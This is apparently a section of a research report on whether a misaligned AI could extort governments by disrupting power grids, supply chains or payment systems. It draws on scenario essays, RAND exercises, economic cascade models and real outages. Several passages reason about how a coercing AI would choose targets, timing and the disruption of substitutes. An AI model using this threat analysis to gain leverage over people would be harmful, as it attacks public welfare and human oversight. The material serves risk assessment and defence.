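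Officials gain by waiting if the daily cost of an outage falls as people adapt, but if it rises, an AI can let the outage continue and expect a better offer later. The $2.26 trillion estimate is consistent with either a falling or a rising daily cost.

### A cascade that nobody intends

The 2025 essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, published on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, describes a hypothetical disaster in July 2028 that begins when a minor bug hits a company that manages traffic for many large internet services. The services' AI agents, programs that act without waiting for human approval, rent servers from other cloud firms. The agents at those firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Businesses fall back on their own servers, which use so much electricity that agents at the power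 utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars lose their connection and pull over, and ambulances get stuck behind them. Meanwhile, millions of small investors' agents trade on the turmoil, until the authorities temporarily shut all markets and engineers restore some order. By then, hundreds of people have died and stocks have lost trillions of dollars in value.

Each agent in the story does its job, and most are following a sensible backup plan. The plans fail because they all draw on the same spare capacity. A company's plan to move to another cloud provider may not work if a thousand companies move to that provider on the same morning. The story describes tight coupling better than most stories about a scheming AI do, and it could be useful to people who run networks even if no AI ever becomes misaligned.

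But the cascade gives nobody any leverage. No agent planned it, so none is making demands, and none could stop it in return for a concession. A misaligned AI might start such a cascade deliberately, but it would then have to persuade officials that it could stop a process involving millions of agents it didn't control. The speed and unpredictability that make a cascade frightening also make it a poor bargaining tool. They matter less to an AI that only wants to do damage, although even in the essay people restore order after some days. The trillions lost in share value are also a different kind of loss from the trillions in the blackout estimate, because share prices can recover but electricity that wasn't delivered can't be recovered.

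The essay presents itself as fiction and concedes that experts could quibble with its details. It argues that governments have neglected failures involving many agents, partly because consultancies earn more by advising companies on protecting themselves. Some policy analysts have since taken up the theme. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and lists contagion between systems among their harms.

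### Officials facing a silent opponent

In an exercise, real people make the choices that an author would make for the characters in a story, and they can get stuck in places the author didn't foresee. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former American government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

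In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

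The players could not settle on a response until they knew who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. They did find some steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

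Shutting down computer-controlled equipment proved just as hard. Players in every run doubted that the government could do it on a wide scale, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. Private companies own much of the equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. The players also expected their emergency measures to cause serious economic and social harm, but could not say how much. In two runs they argued over whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some favoured this as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

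Once they knew that an AI was responsible, players in all four runs wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives so they could communicate with it. The exercise did not test whether they would make concessions, because the AI asked for nothing. It suggests another drawback of anonymity for a coercing AI, since officials who blamed China might start a war that did not benefit the AI. Smith and colleagues do not treat the players' choices as a forecast. The exercises were meant to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want, and a two-hour tabletop exercise cannot reproduce weeks of blackouts and angry voters.

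Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), shows why the players had so few options. Vermeer considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity, and finds all three unreliable. The measures are exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to create electromagnetic pulses, trying to shut down the internet, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

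The first two options would cause economic disruption on the scale that people fear from the AI itself. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions. The pulses could cripple power grids while the targeted computers survived inside their buildings, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a war. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably still be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. This redundancy usually protects people from disruptions, but here it would also protect the AI. Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if it weakened the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than humanity's ability to keep resisting. An AI that could restore itself from backups might be weakened less than humanity.

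In the bargaining models, a target that can shut down its opponent without much harm to itself has little reason to make concessions. If the only way to shut down the AI would cause a worse blackout than the AI is threatening, officials cannot credibly threaten to use it, and the AI's position improves. However, Vermeer deliberately considers an extreme case, leaving out attempts to deter or persuade the AI and local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Local measures might well be enough against an AI running in a few known places, and they would do far less damage.

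### What 272 experts expected

Surveys can show whether such fears are common among people who work on AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, with three rounds in late 2025. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation that can't be priced, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

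If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at cyberattacks, and put reckless competition between developers at 16.6%. With practical safeguards in place, their estimates stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five, including the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. For most of the risks, the experts named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

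The rating for finance fits the concern about markets and payments, but the other numbers are harder to apply. The survey has no separate category for economic disruption by a misaligned AI. The topic overlaps with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers misuse, accidents and misalignment, so the 21.5% is weak evidence about any one of them. The $100 billion threshold for catastrophe is also low for this subject. The blackout estimate of $2.26 trillion is more than 20 times as high, although it describes a disaster from which people recover. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not match one another, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk.

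The answers are pessimistic. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, which would lower the figure, but not below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

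The experts were also very uncertain. They put substantial probability on middling harm as well as on catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues interpret as more doubt about how bad the harm will be than about whether it will happen. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval around the panel's average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual experts can differ much more widely than that. Agreement after three rounds is also weak evidence, since people who read the same arguments may come to share the same mistake.

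### Turning stories into loss estimates

Insurers have long had to price events that have never happened, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeatedly doing the same for advanced AI. Its model is an American terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 sent insurers a description of a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner, time of day and wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. For AI, one group would write detailed scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was, and decision-makers would receive the combined results.

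They begin from a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, disasters happen at random at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on when the disaster happens. Suppose underwriters expected a trillion-dollar blackout caused by AI once every 50 years on average. The expected loss would be $20 billion a year, although about 98% of years would pass without one. A government could compare that $20 billion with the yearly cost of precautions such as spare transformers and staff who can run the grid by hand.

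An estimate based only on past events would put the loss from AI coercion at zero, because no case is known. Carpenter and colleagues call this reliance on past events the Lucretius problem. Their method is to describe events that nobody had imagined, so that someone can at least put a number on them. They want underwriters to be independent of the scenario writers, and they expect detailed stories to restrain alarm as well as complacency. When a story spells out every step, an underwriter has more chances to ask what would have to go wrong. For the grid scenario, an underwriter might ask why engineers could not disconnect the AIs in the first week. The $2.26 trillion estimate assumes three months without addressing that question.

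Vivid details make a scenario feel more plausible, even though each extra event it requires makes it less probable. Keeping the underwriters separate from the scenario writers makes their estimates more disciplined, but the estimates are still opinions rather than measurements, because there is no record of past claims to check them against.

The simplest formula also suits accidents better than threats. An AI seeking leverage would time its attack for, say, a cold week when gas stocks were low, so the timing and size of the loss would be linked. Officials might also give in to a credible threat before any loss occurred. The formula would then give a loss of zero, even though the concession might be the largest cost. To cover coercion, underwriters would need to estimate how likely the target was to concede and what the concession would cost. Both depend on how long the disruption would last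 and how far it would spread.

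## Economic models of how far a disruption spreads

To estimate what a disruption would cost a whole economy, economists often start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When productivity in one industry falls slightly, national output falls by the size of that drop multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP:

percentage fall in output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage fall in the industry's productivity

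If electricity sales equal 4% of GDP and the industry becomes 1% less productive, national output falls by 0.04%. In an efficient economy, the price of a good reflects what the last unit is worth to its buyers, so in a small shortfall they lose value roughly equal to what they would have paid for the missing units. The calculation doesn't require knowing which companies buy from which, because the sales figures already reflect that.

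Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's rule can be badly wrong for large shocks. Walmart's sales and America's electricity production each equal about 4% of GDP, so under the rule an equally large cut to either would do the same harm. But Walmart's customers can go to another shop, while a factory without electricity has to stop. The rule misses this difference because it uses prices from before the shock. When something buyers can't do without becomes scarce, its price rises sharply, and each further unit lost does more harm than the one before.

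In Baqaee and Farhi's simulation of the American economy, a severe shock to oil and gas reduced output more than a severe shock to any other industry, although oil and gas was not the largest. A severe shock to retail, which had similar sales, did much less damage. This is partly because almost every industry uses energy, so consumers can't avoid a shortage by buying different products. Almost every industry also relies on payment systems, so consumers couldn't avoid a payments disruption that way either.

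### An input that is hard to replace

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of electricity relative to wages leads firms to use about 5% less electricity for each hour of work. At an elasticity of zero, firms need the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame.

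A standard formula for production with two inputs shows how much this matters:

Y = [0.96 × L^r + 0.04 × E^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, E is the input that becomes scarce, L is everything else, and σ is the elasticity. Y, E and L all start at 1, when E makes up 4% of costs. A disruption then halves E and leaves L unchanged. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and E^r is 2, so output is 1 ÷ (0.96 + 0.08), or 0.962, a loss of 3.8%. If σ is 0.1, then r is −9 and E^r is 512. The bracket comes to 21.44, and output falls to 0.711, a loss of 29%. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^0.96 × E^0.04, and Hulten's rule holds even for large shocks if the percentages are compounded.

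| Elasticity | Output lost if 10% of the input is missing | If 25% is missing | If 50% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 29% |
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% shortage causes a loss only slightly larger than if the input were easy to replace, but a 50% shortage causes a 29% loss. If spare capacity and manual fallback restored half of the missing supply, that loss would fall to 4.4%. An AI that wanted leverage would therefore have to cut supply deeply and stop people from restoring even part of it.

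Low elasticities of substitution are realistic, at least at first. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies, including one of the 2011 Japanese earthquake, that estimate the elasticities between firms' inputs to be well below 1 and sometimes close to zero. Their main simulation uses 0.5 between labour and purchased inputs, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs.

Baqaee and Farhi also apply their method to the oil crises of the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1980, world production of crude oil fell about 13% below its trend. Oil sales had been 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.23% of output. But by 1979 higher prices had raised oil's share to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, they estimate a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as much. If the shortage alone caused the rise in oil's share, the two-input formula implies an elasticity of about 0.08.

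Although that elasticity is very low, the loss was well under 1% of output because the cut was small. Baqaee and Farhi expect that the true loss was larger, since their calculation leaves out effects on employment and investment. Even so, disrupting a vital input does not necessarily cause an economy to collapse.

### The first month and the rest of the year

Substitution gets easier with time. A bakery whose gas supply fails can't bake the next day, but it may be able to install electric ovens within months. Economists in Germany disagreed in 2022 about how quickly a whole economy could make such changes if Russian gas stopped. Baqaee and Farhi treat workers as hard to move between industries in the short run and easier to move later, but they don't measure how fast substitution gets easier.

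Moving workers into a disrupted industry can limit the loss as much as finding a substitute for its product. Suppose a breakdown halves the productivity of an industry that employs 4% of all workers, and nothing can replace what it makes. If nobody can change jobs, national output halves. If workers can move freely, Baqaee and Farhi's equations give a loss of only 3.8%, because the industry expands to 7.7% of the workforce and makes up most of the shortfall. Manual fallback works in much the same way when clerks take over from a failed computer, but it helps only where extra people can do the work, as they can with processing invoices but not with generating electricity.

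A hypothetical example shows how rising elasticity affects the total loss. Suppose half of the 4% input is missing for a year, and the elasticity is 0.1 in the first month, 0.5 for the next five months and 1 after that. Output is down 29% in the first month, 3.8% over the next five months and 2.7% over the last six. The loss for the year is 5.4%, almost half of it from the first month. In an economy the size of America's, the daily loss would fall from about $23 billion to about $3 billion at the start of the second month.

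On this timetable, an AI would have to get its concession within weeks, because officials who held out for the first month would have little left to fear. But a disruption may do very little damage while warehouses and fuel tanks are still full, so the worst period probably comes after stocks run out and before substitutes arrive. An outage that ended before stocks ran out would put little pressure on anyone. For a product with no realistic substitute, the worst period could last for years. Oil's share of world GDP did not return to its earlier level until 1986, after Saudi Arabia had flooded the market.

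### How much one company matters

Models of whole industries can't show what happens when a single company fails. Baqaee and Farhi point out that companies in the same industry can usually replace one another, which should limit the damage. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions among 91,595 companies in Hungary, using anonymised value-added-tax records from Hungary's central bank to work out who sold to whom in 2017.

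In a model by Diem and his co-authors, one company stops buying and selling. Its customers cut production because they lack an input, and its suppliers cut production because they have lost orders. Those companies' own customers and suppliers then do the same, and this repeats until a round changes no company's output by more than 1% of its original level. They assume that manufacturers and other physical producers need physical inputs but can do without services for a while. A tyre maker, for example, has to stop without rubber but can carry on without consultants. The first company's economic systemic risk index is the share of the whole network's output lost by the end.

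The median company scores 0.00017%. Only 165 companies score above 1%, but 32 of them score about 23% each, meaning that the failure of any one would affect nearly a quarter of national production. Together, these 32 account for 45% of the sum of all scores. About two-thirds of them depend on one another so heavily that if one fails, the others in that group fail too. The remaining third supply that group, and some are small. The largest of the 32 is about 10,000 times the size of the smallest, so a list of the country's biggest companies would be a poor guide to which failures would do the most damage.

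The results depend heavily on how easily customers can find another supplier, which the model estimates from market share. If a supplier with 5% of its market fails, the model counts only a twentieth of the loss to its customers, because they can presumably buy from the other 95%. When Diem and colleagues removed this assumption, the group of highest-risk companies grew from 32 to 743, and the loss from each rose to 30%. When they kept it but treated every input as essential, the group had 66 companies, each causing a 42% loss. When they treated no inputs as essential, the group disappeared. Choosing between these assumptions requires a judgement about how replaceable suppliers are, which tax records alone can't settle.

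There are other reasons to doubt the 23%. The model leaves out imports and exports, which matter a lot to a small, open economy. It also doesn't specify how long a round of cuts takes, which could be a day or a month. Stocks and overtime probably absorb most short stoppages, and the 23% is probably closer to what a long failure might do if nobody found a way around it. If the figure applied to short stoppages, a week-long strike at any of 32 companies would be a national emergency.

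A few dozen critical companies would be tempting targets for an AI seeking leverage, but they are few enough for a government to protect. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Diem and colleagues suggested backup suppliers for critical products and compulsory stockpiles at the riskiest companies. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), which presents faster software for calculating the index, reports that governments have since used such results in their work on supply-chain resilience. Only 20 of the 32 companies in the group in 2016 were still in it a year later, so an old map of the network would mislead both attackers and defenders.

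### Failures that happen together

The Hungarian study considers one failure at a time. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) applies nearly the same model to failures of pairs and small groups among 86,385 companies in Ecuador. In a simple example from the paper, a factory has two suppliers. If either fails, the small network around the factory loses 40% of its output, because the other supplier keeps the factory half running. If both fail, the network loses all its output, more than the two separate losses combined.

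If the two companies in the most extreme pair found in the Ecuadorian data failed separately, their losses would add up to 0.36% of national output. If they failed together, the model gives a loss of 94%, about 257 times as much. But such pairs are very rare. Among two million pairs chosen at random, only 0.14% did more than four times as much damage together as separately, and most of those did very little damage in absolute terms. On average, failing together increased a pair's losses by only 0.71%.

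A country could have decades of ordinary accidents without discovering its most dangerous combinations of failures. An adversary that chose its targets might do far more harm than accidents do, but it would need detailed knowledge of who supplies whom, which tax authorities keep confidential. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* adds that companies' choices of supplier may make a network robust to small shocks but vulnerable to large ones.

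The 94% figure is hard to take literally. In the same model, each of 64 Ecuadorian companies could reduce national output by more than 80% on its own, compared with 23% for the riskiest companies in Hungary. Fialkowski and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out stocks, changing prices, imports and the search for new suppliers. They also say that the cascades might take months, which would make their results an upper bound. People would then have time to adjust in ways the model leaves out. The model's more credible lesson is that two suppliers protect a customer only if they don't fail together. A company that relies on a backup may not know what else the backup depends on.

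### A bank that cannot pay

A disruption can spread within hours among banks that rely on one another's payments. In *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) examined this with a "pre-mortem", which assumes a disaster has happened and works out the consequences. In the main case, a cyberattack stops one of the five most active American banks from sending payments through the network that banks use to pay one another.

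Suppose bank B has $10 million in its account, expects $50 million from bank A and owes bank C $60 million. If A can't send anything, B can pay C only $10 million, and C may then have to delay its own payments. If A can still receive payments, money that other banks need builds up in its account. If B doesn't know what has happened to A, or which bank might be next, it may keep its $10 million and pay C nothing. This liquidity hoarding is prudent for each bank, but when many banks do it at once, payments stop even between banks that weren't attacked.

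Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee estimate that if one of the five banks failed to send payments, 31% of the network would be impaired on average, and considerably more on some days. Their estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 38%. If the other banks responded by hoarding, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. They also found that attacks on groups of small banks could impair a large part of the network, and that banks' reliance on the same outside companies connects them further.

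At the US economy's present size, 2.5 days of GDP is between $200 billion and $300 billion, depending on whether weekends count. Delayed payments of that size aren't a loss in the way that spoiled food or an idle factory is, because the money still arrives. The amount is also small relative to normal payment flows. In Britain, 2.5 days of GDP would be less than a tenth of what CHAPS, the country's high-value payment system, handles in one day. Serious damage begins when delays last long enough for companies to miss payroll or default on debts.

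A central bank can do a lot about the shortage of money. The missing funds are still in bank A's account, so the banks that were expecting them need equivalent funds, which a central bank can lend against good collateral. In the example, a $50 million loan would let B pay C in full. A public promise to lend to any sound bank would also reduce the motive to hoard, and keeping the settlement system open late would give delayed payments more time to go through the same day.

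But lending doesn't carry out the payments that A's customers have ordered. If A can't identify the recipients, the central bank can't pay them on A's behalf, and wages and supplier payments have to wait until A's systems are repaired or a manual fallback is in place. An AI seeking leverage over a banking system would therefore gain little from making money scarce, because a central bank can create more in minutes. It would gain more from keeping a bank's payment instructions or records unavailable, and how much it could demand would depend on how long they took to restore.

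### A price for a payments attack

In October 2023, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published nine hypothetical disaster scenarios, with cost estimates for 107 countries. They estimated that one of these, a cyberattack on a major financial payments system, would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of this and China $470 billion, according to Claims Journal (2023).

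The $3.5 trillion estimate is a weighted average of losses at three levels of severity, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine reported that these losses range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, so the most severe level can have a weight of no more than about 9%. Someone worried about a capable and persistent AI might give that level much more weight. A weight of one-third would raise the average to at least $6.8 trillion.

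The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reported that the modellers put the chance of the attack at about 3.3%, or once in 30 years. This implies an expected loss of about $117 billion a year. The cyber insurance market took in about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022, and Lloyd's said that insurance would cover only a small part of the damage. The 3.3% is a judgement, since no attack of this kind has happened, and it doesn't refer to AI.

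The five-year horizon also makes the total a poor measure of leverage. Payment outages normally last hours or days, so most of a five-year loss would have to come from after-effects, such as failed businesses and cancelled investments. Many of these would follow even if the attacker stopped at once, so a concession wouldn't prevent them. An AI that threatened a $3.5 trillion attack would therefore have much more leverage than one that had already carried it out.

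### Opponents who adapt and governments that respond

Most of these models apply a single shock and then calculate how it spreads. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out that a cyberattack differs from severe weather because a strategic attacker can choose the target and the timing. Averages, such as the pre-mortem's 31% across days, therefore understate the danger, since an attacker would look for a day when the damage would be worse.

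An AI could also keep adapting after the first disruption. If people switched to a second supplier, the AI might disrupt that one too, and substitution would not get easier over time as economists expect it to. In the invented timetable, the first month's loss of 29% would then continue all year instead of falling below 4%. But each new disruption would require access to another system and give investigators more evidence about the culprit. The most important question these estimates leave open is whether an AI could disrupt substitutes as fast as people found them, and it can't be answered from economic data.

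Governments also adapt. In an emergency, officials would probably send scarce fuel to power stations and hospitals first and leave pleasure boats without any, whereas the Hungarian model assumes that a supplier with half its usual output gives every customer half its usual order. They can release stocks, suspend rules that slow imports and pay companies to keep spare equipment running. These measures reduce the damage from a shortage, and therefore how much a target would concede to end it.

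Official action also causes harm, though, as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise expected. In the air traffic outage of November 2026, the authorities kept planes on the ground because flying without reliable radar and radio would have been dangerous. A supply-chain model in which planes fly whenever they have fuel and crew would have missed most of the cancelled flights.

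## Accidental failures and how well fallback worked

Economic models have to assume how long stocks last, how quickly people find substitutes and how much they can do by hand. When an accident stops a service without warning, researchers can measure some of this by comparing what followed with a normal day. The best-documented recent case began at 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, when the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity.

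### Collapse and restart

The Spanish grid blacked out on 28 April 2025 after its voltage rose too high. Generators disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their disconnection pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists many interacting causes, including weak voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), and the last link to France failed 27 seconds after the first large loss.

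During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, emergency systems automatically cut off some customers to save the rest. They worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage, and the collapse continued. Manual fallback is little help against a failure that spreads in seconds. Operators had reserve equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

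The Iberian grid failure barely spread beyond the border. The links to France disconnected automatically, and although a small area of south-west France briefly lost power, supply continued as normal in the rest of Europe. The Iberian grid was tightly coupled internally but could separate from its neighbours, much as Perrow found with systems that failed in the year 2000.

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few stations that can start on their own, a procedure called a black start, and build outwards from them. Several black starts failed in Spain, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. France and Morocco also supplied electricity. Broken voice links at local distributors and power stations slowed the work. Portugal's grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission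 grid at about 04:00. The Spanish grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

If an AI had caused this blackout and issued a demand that afternoon, it would have had only an evening to bargain. It would also have had to prove it was responsible to officials who did not yet know what had happened. Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack the next day, but the panel took almost 11 months to publish its full explanation.

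### Backup that runs down

Mobile phones worked at first in much of Portugal during the blackout because base stations have batteries. These last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and generators support only the most critical sites. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to track the loss of service as the batteries ran down. Within two hours, just over 10% of users had no service. By late evening, more than a third had none, and in the worst-affected areas more than 60% had none.

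Service losses varied widely between operators. At the worst point, about 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with almost 70% of Vodafone's and more than 90% of DIGI's. MEO had large batteries at many sites. DIGI was a newer and smaller network, and its customers stayed cut off for more than a day. As capacity fell, demand rose because people whose home internet had failed turned to their phones. Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reported that Portugal's emergency number worked where at least one mobile network survived but was very hard to reach from fixed lines.

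The internet's core held up better during the blackout. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large exchanges, where networks pass data to one another, fell by between 33% and 70% but never stopped. Hours later, backup generators began to fail at one large data centre. This disturbed internet routing worldwide more than the national blackout had.

The early hours of a blackout are therefore a poor guide to the later ones, because backup power runs out. If the power had stayed off for two days, most of the batteries that kept phones working on the first afternoon would have been drained. Larger reserves would last longer, perhaps until engineers had finished their repairs. A Portuguese parliamentary group has proposed at least 72 hours of independent power for critical sites, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout*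 (2026). That is at least three times as long as the blackout lasted anywhere.

### Shops that stayed open

Some shops had a fallback for taking payments during the blackout and others didn't, which allows a rough comparison. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain’s Payment Systems*, compared that Monday with a similar one three weeks earlier. At the worst moments, card payments in small shops fell by more than 80%, partly because many of the shops had closed. Card payments in large shops hardly fell in the early afternoon. Large shops were more likely to have generators, and some could accept cards without a network connection. A few served customers whom other shops had turned away.

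Small shops had no power for their tills, scales and invoicing systems, so a shopkeeper who could take payment might still have been unable to weigh the goods. Card terminals were seldom the obstacle, since their batteries last about 24 hours in normal use.

| Type of payment | Day of the blackout | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | −55% | +9% | +33% |
| Cash withdrawals | −34% | +114% | +105% |
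| Bizum (instant transfers by phone) | −75% | +78% | +132% |

The changes are relative to comparable normal days. People made up for missed phone transfers within two days. They also withdrew far more cash than the outage had kept them from withdrawing on Monday, probably in case the power failed again. They did not make up for all the card payments, because some purchases, such as restaurant lunches, were lost rather than postponed.

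Meanwhile, the systems banks use to settle with one another worked normally. The computers behind the euro area's shared platforms are in Italy and Germany, and Spanish banks had backup power at their head offices. High-value payments can evidently continue even when people cannot buy basic goods such as bread.

### The bill for a day without power

Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain differ by a factor of four. Spain's main business lobby put the loss at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP, and said refineries could need a week or more to restart fully (Insurance Journal, *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, about half of it from lost industrial production (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*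 used card and cash data to estimate a loss of less than €400 million. Household spending fell by 34% on the day, but people made up more than half of the drop over the next two days. The CaixaBank figure assumes that only household spending changed, so it leaves out damaged ovens and idle factories.

We can use these estimates to check the value of lost load that Stix and colleagues used for their three-month blackout, which was at least $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Spain was using about 25 gigawatts when the power failed. Supply returned gradually, so if the blackout was equivalent to ten hours without any power, about 250,000 megawatt-hours went undelivered. The lobby's estimate then works out at roughly $7,300 per megawatt-hour, the government's at $3,600 and CaixaBank's at $1,800. All three are below $10,000, partly because people could postpone purchases for a day, which would be much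 harder to do for three months.

Even the highest estimate of the loss is about a third of Spain's economic output for one day, or €33 per person. Under the simple rule for when a target gives in, a loss of this size would make the target give in only to a modest demand.

Deaths matter more to a government than lost sales, but they are harder to count. Officials reported eight, four of them from fires or from fumes produced by generators and other substitutes for mains power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared the number of people who died with the number who would normally have died, and estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the first three days, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power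 outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier produced a similar estimate of 147, but its interval included zero.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have, or ordinary variation in deaths over seven days may have hidden the effect. The weather was also mild. They cite research that found about 11% more deaths in Tokyo in the three days after a typhoon cut the power in 2019, compared with 2.4% more in Spain.

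### One update, millions of machines

Unlike a blackout, which affects one region, a software fault can affect the same kind of machine everywhere. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, and crash again when they restarted. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. According to Microsoft, the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they were concentrated in large organisations, including airlines, hospitals and banks.

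Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than a thousand people. Because thousands of organisations worked in parallel, roughly 99% of Windows systems running CrowdStrike were back online in about ten days.

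Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Some Indian passengers travelled with handwritten boarding passes. American Airlines was running almost normally by the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. Although Delta had restarted many of its computers by then, the software that matched crews to aircraft couldn't catch up with all the changes. Matching crews by hand is harder than writing boarding passes, because staff have to work out where thousands of pilots are and which of them may legally fly.

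In England, many family doctors lost their appointment and records system and turned to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments for the day but kept its emergency departments open. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine. Financial markets mostly kept trading, although the London Stock Exchange's news service failed and some bank staff couldn't log in. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, with health care and banking losing the most.

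In the Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025, by contrast, both the fault and the repair were in one place. Two automated processes at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service. The automation couldn't correct the error, so engineers fixed it by hand in just under three hours. Other Amazon services that relied on the database didn't recover until the afternoon, about 15 hours after the outage began.

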